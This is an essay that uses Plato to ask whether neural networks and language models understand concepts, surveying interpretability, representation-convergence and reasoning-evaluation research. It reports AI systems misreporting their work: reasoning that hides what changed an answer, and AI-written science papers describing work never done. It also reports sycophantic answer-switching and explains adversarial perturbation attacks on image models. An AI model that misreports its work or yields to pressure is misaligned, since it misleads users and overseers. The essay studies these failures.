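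A text about cats puts the units at (1, 0), which scores 1 for cats and −0.5 each for bridges and taxes. If the network replaces negative scores with 0, only the score for cats remains. A text about a cat on a bridge puts the units at (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 for both cats and bridges, half what each would score alone. This arrangement, which researchers call superposition, works best when few topics occur together. For example, most texts about cats don't mention taxes.

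A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It expresses the activity of one layer with a much larger set of units and is trained to rebuild the original activity from them. It could do this by copying the numbers across, so training also penalises it unless nearly all its units stay close to 0 for any given input. This pushes it to give each common ingredient its own unit. Researchers then read the texts that activate a unit most strongly and name the unit, for example "cats".

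The number of features researchers find depends partly on the size of the autoencoder. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how a feature for "math" may split into features for "algebra" and "geometry" as the autoencoder grows. A cat feature might similarly split into features for different breeds.

Researchers also found a less obvious problem, which they call absorption. Suppose an autoencoder has one unit for cats and another for Siamese cats. Training penalizes using both units for a text about a Siamese more than using one, so it may leave only the Siamese unit active. The "cat" unit then responds to all cats except Siamese ones. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it most strongly would never notice the gap. Like the definitions that Socrates rejected as too narrow, the unit leaves out cases it should cover, though the fault may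 lie in the autoencoder and not in the network under study.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-documented feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, describes the feature's results on three tests.

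- **Does it respond to all the instances?** The feature responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to other languages and to photographs.
- **Does it respond only to those?** A feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also have passed the previous test. This one responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, but reached its strongest activity only for the Golden Gate.
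- **Does changing it change behaviour?** When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought every conversation round to the bridge. Asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The last test matters because a state can carry information that the network never uses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, includes use in a set of conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to use that information, using it must enable reliable behaviour towards the thing, and the state must help cause that behaviour. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent those inks for a traveller who only uses it to find streets. Similarly,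 a cat feature that only varies with the presence of cats would not meet these conditions. Yetman leaves open whether such representations are concepts, and whether they are about the world or only about text.

Even a perfect Golden Gate Bridge feature would not show that networks can form general concepts, because it unites many appearances of a single object, while a cat feature has to unite many different cats. Templeton and colleagues' feature for trains, ferries and bridges is closer to a cat feature. It even responded to wormholes, which is either a mistake or a sensible extension of the idea.

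The evidence for animals seems thinner, and no published test of a cat feature seems to match the one for the bridge. Olah and colleagues found that some units in an image classifier detect dogs' heads facing left, others detect heads facing right, and later units combine the two. This is a small but clear case of a network uniting different views of one kind of animal. Beckmann and Queloz describe cats as forming a cluster because they all score highly for furriness and pointed ears, but they offer this as an illustration and cite no experiment.

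### Elephant skin and altered pixels

A network may also group cats by a feature that has little to do with being a cat. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another. One showed a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

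Among answers that matched either the outline or the surface, 96% of people's answers matched the outline, compared with only 22% of ResNet-50's. Training the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of different paintings, which made surface texture useless as a clue, raised its figure to 81%. The network had been capable of learning shapes, but training on ordinary photographs did little to encourage this.

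Changes too small for people to see can also change a network's answer. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a picture that a network labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and changed every pixel very slightly. The network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers at MIT later altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that a network labelled it "guacamole".

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this as the result of many small changes adding up. Suppose a simple classifier has 10,000 inputs and its weights have an average size of 0.1. For a picture of a cat, the weighted inputs add up to 4, which means a 98% probability of "cat". An attacker changes every input by 0.01, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001 on average, but together they lower it by 10, to −6, which reduces the probability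 of "cat" to about 0.2%.

One reply is that the network is responding to something real. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019 with small pictures in ten categories. They altered each picture slightly so that a network would put it in a randomly chosen category, and labelled it accordingly. Most of the labels looked wrong to people. A picture of a cat, for example, might be labelled "ship". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations that made a network classify a picture as a ship must therefore contain patterns, invisible to people, that occur more often in real photographs of ships than in photographs of other things.

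Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, so a network that relies on it isn't simply malfunctioning. But a regularity in photographs can be real without having anything to do with what makes an animal a cat. This also applies to the outlines that people prefer, as the genet shows. Shape is the better clue mainly because it survives more changes, such as shaving or dyeing the cat.

The invisible patterns may slightly affect people too. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered copies of the same picture and asked which looked more like a cat. One copy had been altered to look like a cat to neural networks, and people chose it slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255.

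Newer image models rely more on shape. In 2023, Google's ViT-22B followed the outline 87% of the time when outline and texture conflicted. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues argued that tests forcing a choice between shape and texture had given a misleading picture of older networks. When they removed one kind of clue at a time, they found that these networks depended mostly on local shapes, such as an ear or a paw, rather than on texture.

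Networks have had more trouble with tiny changes designed to fool them. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported that their best network trained to resist such changes classified 74% of small altered pictures correctly, and estimated that people would get about 90% right. In 2025, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported that slight alterations made GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 describe a picture as showing something else more than 90% of the time. OpenAI has since replaced these models, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

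### Good methods alongside bad ones

A network that sometimes relies on texture or invisible patterns may still have good general methods as well. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models have both. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections, and distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing or property, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
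- Understanding the state of the world connects concepts with one another, for example in the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule, as in the network that stopped memorising sums and learned to add on a clock.

One argument that language models understand concepts is that training them to predict text favors forming features. A model that can tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge is better at predicting the words that follow a description of either. Training doesn't favor learning distinctions that never improve predictions. The resulting features function in some of the ways that concepts do in people, since they group very different inputs together and affect what the model does next.

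Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that models understand things as people do. Models have room for many methods, and training does little to remove the poor ones, so several usually run at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that estimated the answer at roughly 92 and others that worked out its last digit. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it used one pathway that favoured sports in general and another that linked Jordan with basketball.

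The methods work together in these examples, but a bad method can also overrule a good one. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument. But the models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the argument's content. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another.

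If this is right, a network could recognise cats using a feature that covers nearly all of them, alongside a few hundred shortcuts based on things like sofas, whiskers and common phrases about cats. We couldn't tell from a correct answer which of these had produced it. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at noticing when a shortcut conflicts with a principle and overriding it. That seems true of people at their best, though perhaps not of most people most of the time.

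### Are features only artefacts of the method?

Some critics doubt that features exist. In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse researchers who study the insides of AI systems of reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They were responding to an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV called for more such research.

Weatherby and colleagues' main comparison is with the history of IQ. Early psychologists gave people many different tests and used factor analysis to summarise how the scores went together. They then treated the summary as a single thing in the head, general intelligence, which each test measured imperfectly. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called this "a Platonic belief" and pointed out that factor analysis will produce a summary of any set of measurements. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying it on oak trees, boat speeds, cat whiskers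 and film reviews.

There is some evidence that sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. An autoencoder always returns a set of features, and a researcher can usually name many of them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares autoencoders applied to trained language models with autoencoders applied to networks whose weights were still random. The usual summary scores were often similar for both, although some features of the trained models clearly came from learning. A good average score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned the features an autoencoder returns.

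The best answer to the charge of reification is that researchers can change a feature and see what happens. When Templeton and colleagues turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude began talking about the bridge, so something in the model must connect that feature with the bridge. Nobody could run the same test on a person's general intelligence. Weatherby and colleagues also complain that almost everything is correlated with almost everything else. Yetman accepts this, which is why he requires a causal role and not just a correlation.

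Still, ten times the normal maximum is far outside the model's ordinary range. Pushing a direction that hard shows that it can make the model talk about the bridge, but not that the model normally relies on that direction or that everything it knows about the bridge depends on it.

The program Othello-GPT provides evidence that doesn't depend on autoencoders. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues later used linear probes, simple programs trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activity. The probes detected with almost perfect accuracy whether each of the 64 squares held one of the current player's discs, one of the opponent's or none. When researchers changed the network's record of a disc, it produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

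It is hard to accuse the Othello researchers of reification, because they knew what was on each square and looked for it in the network, rather than inventing the board to summarise their measurements. Researchers could look for cats in the same way. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They wrote pairs of examples with the same sentence structure, only one of which contained the concept, so that a probe couldn't rely on the wording. Probes with fewer than 80 adjustable numbers still detected the concepts fairly accurately. This shows that the models carry the information, but showing that they use it would take an intervention like the one on the Othello board.

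### Do different networks agree?

If the way a network represents cats is only an accident of its training, another network will probably represent them differently. Agreement between networks would suggest that their representations reflect something outside the networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are coming to agree. They found that as image models and language models get larger, they increasingly treat the same things as similar, although one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. The researchers think both are heading towards "a shared statistical model of reality", which they compare to Plato's ideal reality.

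They suggest this might happen because a network that has to do many tasks has fewer solutions open to it, a larger network is more likely to find the best solution, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

Researchers measure agreement between an image model and a language model by giving pictures to the first and their captions to the second. They then find each item's nearest neighbours in both models. The score is the average proportion of neighbours that the two models share. The toy example below has five items and counts the two nearest neighbours of each.

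| Item | Nearest in the image model | Nearest in the language model | Proportion shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | Siamese, fox | Siamese, sofa | 0.5 |
| Siamese | Tabby, fox | Tabby, sofa | 0.5 |
| Fox | Tabby, Siamese | Tabby, Siamese | 1 |
| Sofa | Armchair, tabby | Armchair, tabby | 1 |
| Armchair | Sofa, Siamese | Sofa, tabby | 0.5 |

The score is 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7. Two models with nothing in common would still score 0.5 on average, because each item has only four possible neighbours. The real test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the ten nearest neighbours of each, so the chance score is about 0.01. A typical pair of models scores 0.135, which is far above chance but means they share only one or two neighbours in ten.

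### Correcting the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of agreement between models rise with the models' size even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that larger models describe each item with more numbers, which leaves more room for accidental matches. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Models with more layers allow more comparisons, so the best match is more likely to be high by chance.

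To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best layers. This gave a threshold that unrelated items would exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

Anything below the threshold counts as 0. If the raw score is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, for example, the corrected score is 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20.

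Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of models. When they measured agreement with a common method that compares the overall arrangement of all the items, its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured agreement by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree about which things are close to one another, but not about how far apart they are or how the whole collection is arranged. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and see it as a more modest version of the Platonic one.

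*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The measure that held up was local and ignored distances, while most of those that failed were global and depended on distances. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It repeatedly adds the shortest link between items that aren't yet connected, even indirectly, until all the items are connected. Two models agree to the extent that they end up with the same links.

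On this measure, agreement also rose with model size, but it fell sharply once the links had to be similar in length too. Under a moderate version of this requirement, a link 10% longer in one model than in the other counted for 0.39 instead of 1, and average agreement fell to about 35% of its former level. Under a stricter version, it fell to about 6%. So the networks seem to relate the same things to each other, even across the whole collection, but differ in how closely they relate them.

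All these results come from the same 1,024 pictures, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues is far too few. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. If the collection contains only two cars, both models will pair them. With a million pictures, the image model finds a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

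Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024. That must be right, and agreement held steady when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. But pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement under the same strict test, so its strictness doesn't explain the whole fall.

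Koepke and colleagues also checked whether agreement has continued to rise as language models have improved. When they measured improvement with tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent models showed less agreement than the trend among older models would predict. When they used two of the language tests from Huh and colleagues' work, the trend partly continued.

Longer captions didn't close the gap between image models and language models either. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words, so missing detail wasn't the only problem. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. For cats, this would mean that both group cats together but differ in which cats they represent as most alike. This conclusion fits less well with their finding that agreement within single categories of picture reached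 77–85% of the level that pairs of image models reach, compared with 51–58% for all the pictures together.

### A Form, a statistical model or a universal?

Plato's Forms are unchanging, exist apart from their instances and explain why the instances are as they are. What networks share could change if developers retrained them on different data, exists only in the networks, and doesn't explain why cats are as they are. It is more like what Forms would be if they were thoughts in our minds, as the *Parmenides* suggests at one point. Parmenides replies that a thought must be of something, and his reply applies here too. If ten networks agree about cats, this is at most a sign that they have all picked up on the same thing, and we still have to ask what it is.

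Networks may agree about cats because of the nature of cats, or because of the way people photograph and describe them. Several networks trained only on ancient Greek literature would probably all group Persians, Egyptians and Scythians together, because the Greeks called them all barbarians and wrote about them in similar ways. The networks would agree almost perfectly, but Plato would still be right that barbarians are not a real kind. Networks that learn from the same internet may likewise agree because they share a source. It helps if one learns from pictures and another from text, but people chose what to photograph as well as what to write.

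The evidence therefore fits a shared statistical model of overlapping data better than it fits a Form. Such a model records which features tend to occur together. It can be very accurate without including the reason they do, just as a tide table can be accurate without including any information about the moon.

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis takes its name from Aristotle's discussion of relatives, such as *double* and *larger*, which are what they are only in relation to something else. His universals seem closer at first, because he thought that what cats have in common exists in the cats and that we learn it from them. But being close to a Siamese in a network's internal space is a relation like *double* or *larger*, and it doesn't make a tabby a cat, just as being loved by the gods doesn't make an act pious.

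A network's state also cannot *be* the universal. If every cat died tomorrow, Aristotle would say the universal no longer existed, but the network's weights would not change. The state is more like the grasp of the universal, good or poor, that Aristotle thought comes to rest in the soul after many memories of the same thing.

We can check a network's concept of a cat against anatomy and ancestry, not just against more pictures and captions. By those criteria, the hairless sphynx is a cat and the genet is not. If a network's internal grouping included the sphynx and excluded the genet despite their appearance, it would match both the biological classification and the groupings in other networks.

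## Giving an account and defending it under questioning

A network that grouped the hairless sphynx with other cats and left out the genet might still be unable to explain why a genet isn't a cat. By Plato's standard in *The Republic*, it would lack knowledge. Socrates says in Book VII that a person knows what the good is only if he can define it and defend the definition against every objection, appealing to truth and not to opinion. Anyone who can't do this, he says, grasps only a shadow of the good and is dreaming through life.

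A few pages earlier, Plato has Socrates say that people who can't "render and exact an account" in discussion will never know the things they must know. Suzanne translates the phrase as "give and receive a logos". On either translation, people who know must be able to question others' accounts as well as defend their own. LibreTexts' *Dialectic* finds this description about as helpful as telling a would-be pianist just to press the correct keys one after another.

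Nobody can conclusively pass Plato's test, because there may always be another objection, and one good objection is enough to fail. Socrates doesn't claim to have passed it. However, researchers can test four abilities it requires: stating a definition, applying it, explaining one's own verdicts, and changing one's mind only for good reasons.

### Defining a concept and using it

Language models are good at stating definitions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "haiku" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had just defined.

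The researchers begin by asking why exams work for people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives each possible example a 1 if it fits the concept and a 0 if it doesn't. One function, *f*\*, is correct. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the mistaken functions. Suppose everyone who gets CAT wrong either counts foxes as cats or doesn't count sphynxes. Then anyone who answers correctly about a fox and a sphynx has the concept right. They call such a set of questions a keystone.

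A model may make mistakes that people wouldn't. It could answer correctly about the fox and the sphynx and still deny that a cat on a bridge is a cat. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a "potemkin", after the sham villages of Russian legend. They counted how often models that had correctly defined a concept then failed at three tasks.

| Task | Average error rate after a correct definition | Best model | Worst model |
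|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% (guessing gives 50%) | 24% | 33% |
| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% | 29% | 52% |

The paper doubles the error rates for the sorting task so that guessing scores 1. Its headline figure of 0.55 therefore means about 28% of the answers were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When the researchers asked whether the word rhymed, the model said it didn't.

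Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it. Plato would have doubted this, since the child in the *Theaetetus* lists the letters of one name correctly and misspells the next. Many economics students can recite the definition of Pareto optimality (nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off) and still misjudge an example. Some of the marking also required judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post showed a particular bias. Without scores for people on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is peculiar to machines.

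The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are poor evidence about current systems. The study still gives a good reason not to treat a model's definition of a concept as proof that the model can use it.

The same distinction matters in law. Judges who work from the same statutes can reach different verdicts because they disagree about what law is. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests separately whether a model understands a legal philosophy and whether it can apply that philosophy in legal reasoning. A model might describe a judge's philosophy accurately but decide a case in a way the judge would not.

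### Explaining one's own verdicts

Someone can give a good explanation that doesn't describe how they reached their answer. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is a correct way to add, but the model had instead combined an estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning discloses what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen arguments for the answer but not what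 had changed it.

People do this too. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the swap in about a quarter of cases. In some of the other cases, they justified the choice by pointing to features of the face they had rejected. The experiment differs too much from Chen's for us to compare the percentages, but it shows that people can be sincere and still wrong when they explain their own choices.

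A recent test of AI systems as scientists checked both the quality of their work and whether they reported it honestly. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. Of the 135 papers the systems wrote, about 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work the system hadn't done. Some papers gave figures that contradicted the system's own logs. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 papers without a violation, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six systems wrote none.

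Astra was also the judge and may have assessed its own papers more leniently, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Still, a contradiction between a paper and a log is fairly easy to check. This failure is in one way worse than the one Chen and colleagues found, because these systems had produced a record of what they had done, while a model may have no access to the causes of its own answer.

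Models sometimes give a poor account because of how they are tested. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, asked twelve frontier models to lay out the steps from a moral principle to a verdict. The models scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of this was due to the required output format and the framing of the task.

### Changing one's mind for good reasons

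Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users whether or not they are right. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues had ten language models answer questions and then challenged the answers, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Asking whether someone is sure gives them no new reason to think they are wrong, so a person who had worked out the reasons for an opinion would have kept it.

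A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this test, so we also need to know whether a model changes its answer when it should. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues had three models answer questions in mathematics and medicine, then argued against their answers. The models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 44% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15%. Objections with a citation turned the most right answers into wrong ones.

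Giving way to a citation is sometimes rational. A doctor who hears of a study that contradicts her view should usually take it seriously, even before she reads it. But until she reads it, she is relying on what others have told her, as Plato's jurors do. A model that understood why its answer was right could look for the mistake in the study.

People also give way under pressure. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but almost nobody made the mistake when alone. This task was far easier than the medical questions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the result.

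The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* provides some related evidence about 2026 models. It describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas by Benedict Brady. Instructions to reason in terms of duties or outcomes changed the behaviour of Gemini 3.1 Pro more than that of any other model. Across the models, instructions about duties had more effect than instructions about outcomes. Developers want models to follow instructions, so this isn't necessarily a defect. But an instruction to favour duties gives no reason to favour them, so a model whose verdict depends on that instruction has not justified the verdict.

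Jörg Noller, a philosopher in Munich, says in Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* that models trained in the Socratic method are less inclined to please people and more inclined to pursue the truth. He may be right, but the claim comes without measurements. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* proposes a way to assess how a model handles a thesis, an opposing thesis and a synthesis of the two, instead of marking only its final answer. This is closer to a Socratic conversation than a multiple-choice test is, though Socrates' companions seldom reach a synthesis and usually have to abandon their definition because the objection is right.

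### Judging and writing philosophy

The other half of Plato's requirement is to "exact" an account, which means telling a good argument from a bad one. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which combines three benchmarks of the kind of reasoning used in philosophy and in speculation about the future of AI, where experiments can't settle who is right.

According to Epoch AI, one of the benchmarks, LMCA, has experts rate arguments on seven scales, including strength and correctness, and has the model rate the same arguments. The model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree with one another, so the benchmark's authors estimate that the best possible score is about 85.

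*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that newer models generally judge conceptual arguments better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. This wasn't certain in advance, because the training data presumably contain bad philosophy as well as good, and safety training might have made models reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

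Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure of skill, but Plato wants people to defend their accounts by appealing to the truth rather than opinion, and expert ratings are opinions. A model could also learn what kinds of argument philosophers tend to rate highly without understanding why those arguments work. Asking the model to find and repair a faulty step in an argument would help to rule this out.

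The *AI Philosophy Competition*, announced on the philosophy news site Daily Nous in September 2026, tests whether AI systems can write good philosophy. According to the announcement, entrants could submit up to three essays, mainly generated by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Herman Cappelen. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January.

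*A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an entrant calling itself Clips, an AI agent that had written an essay of about 2,300 words. Clips asked Weinberg for help because the rules require a human "custodian" who gives a real name and handles the correspondence.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words seem intelligent, but if you ask them what they mean, they only repeat themselves. A committee that reads an essay can judge whether it gives a good account, but not whether its author could defend that account against a new objection. We could question an AI system, unlike a dead philosopher, so a competition could add an oral examination.

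Philosophers' standards may also change as AI systems improve. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports on a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues interviewed 16 philosophers over three years and asked them to assess anonymised philosophical responses. As the philosophers became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence, but they also defined more sharply what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking.

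Sixteen people is a small sample, but the worry is general. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) asks whether we would have to change our tests for understanding and creativity again if future systems passed the current ones. Changing the tests can be fair. Fluent prose used to be decent evidence that its author understood the subject, and it makes sense to stop relying on it once machines can produce it without understanding. Plato's test at least has the advantage that nobody designed it to exclude machines.

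Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, says that there are still no well-documented cases of AI systems solving philosophical problems, and that these systems tend to dwell on minor technical points. But he is optimistic because he thinks they can formalise published theories and search for counterexamples on a scale no person could match. If so, they may be better at questioning an account, as Socrates does in the dialogues, than at defending one.

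### What a checked proof shows

AI systems seem to come closest in mathematics to giving accounts that survive every objection. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems, which took an unreleased model about three hours each on average. According to TNW, many of them come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

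No one can object to the reasoning in a proof that Lean accepts. Yet Plato ranks mathematics below dialectic, his name for philosophical questioning, because mathematicians leave their starting points unexamined. Socrates says that if someone builds an argument on a starting point he doesn't know to be true, the argument's consistency can't turn it into knowledge.

Cephalus' definition of justice shows what he means:

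1. An act is just if and only if it returns what the agent borrowed.
2. Giving a sword back to its mad owner returns what the agent borrowed.
3. So giving the sword back is just.

Translated into a formal language, this argument would pass any proof checker because its conclusion follows from its premises, but the first premise is false. If we add a fourth statement, that giving a sword to a madman isn't just, the checker will accept a proof of a contradiction. The statements therefore can't all be true, but the proof doesn't show which one to give up. Socrates' refutations likewise show that his companions' beliefs conflict, but leave the companions to decide which belief to abandon.

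Plato's criticism is less fair to modern mathematics. Mathematicians have dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, for example, and found that other consistent geometries are possible. But they examine their assumptions to see what follows from them, and needn't decide which set is true. Someone who wants to know what justice is can't treat rival definitions as equally good.

In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros that is meant to keep an argument's starting points open to question. It records the premises of each argument and, separately, a claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim is open to challenge from users and in later inquiries. The system uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalised, and for now it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.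 The design addresses Plato's complaint by leaving even valid arguments open to question, though this doesn't show that the system's judgements are good.

Proofs can also fail to explain. Plato criticises students of harmony who measure the notes that sound good together but never ask which numbers are harmonious and why. A proof that nobody can follow may have a similar failing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Weinberg quotes, found OpenAI's manuscripts so badly written that she couldn't read them without AI help, though she also thought there was a lot to learn from them.

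Some philosophers think this doesn't matter. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, criticises colleagues who ask whether anyone would care how a cure for cancer was discovered as long as it worked. Laas, in *Filosoofia automatiseerimisest* ("On the automation of philosophy"), uses the same example to argue that if nobody understands how the cure works, there is nobody to turn to when something goes wrong with it. He also cites Jessica Hullman's point that understanding lets us connect a new solution to what we already know.

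The comparison with medicine seems weaker for philosophy than for mathematics. A patient can benefit from a drug without understanding it, and an engineer can use a theorem without following the proof. But if an AI system told us that justice is doing one's own work, and we couldn't see why, we would gain very little.

### Knowing without being able to say

Skilled people often can't give an account of what they do. English speakers say "a big red balloon", not "a red big balloon", but few could state the rule. In 1964, the American judge Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote that he knew it when he saw it. If these people have knowledge, Plato's test is too strict, and a language model that failed it might have knowledge too.

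Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if the rule is stored in it, as in older AI programs with a database of facts. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule, whatever goes on inside.

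Conforming to a rule is not enough to count as knowledge. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform both to the rule that animals with pointed ears are cats and to the rule that animals with slit pupils are cats. The network's response to a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils could show which rule fits its behaviour better, but not what produces that behaviour.

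A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if some structure inside it makes it follow the rule, even though the rule isn't stated explicitly there. Davies sets three conditions. We must be able to say what the system's internal states are about, the states must have a structure that affects how the system processes them, and the same internal cause must operate in all the cases the rule covers. Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet these conditions. Budding argues that transformers can, and that preliminary evidence suggests some do.

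Her evidence includes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues changed the location a language model had stored for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Berlin. The model then changed its answers to related questions, saying, for example, that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. A single stored association seems to have shaped many different answers, as it would in someone who believed the tower was in Berlin.

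Budding mentions an objection to calling this knowledge. A person needs the concept of a capital to know that Paris is the capital of France, but can follow a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. A model might likewise tacitly follow a rule that fits verdicts that are just without having the concept JUSTICE, so tacit knowledge doesn't by itself show whether the model has the concept.

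Plato has a reply to the argument from skill. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that cookery is only a knack, because the cook can't explain the nature of what he serves or why it pleases people, whereas a doctor can explain why a treatment works. On this view, Stewart had a knack for recognising pornography, and his opinions may all have been true, but he didn't know what pornography is.

This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge". Budding can grant that a model with tacit knowledge of a rule has no account of it, and Plato can grant that the model's correct answers are more than luck. The dispute is more serious if only an account can make true opinions last. In the *Meno*, reasoning about the cause ties opinions down, but an internal structure that governs every verdict might keep them stable without any reasoning. English speakers, for example, don't start saying "a red big balloon"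 because someone asks whether they are sure.

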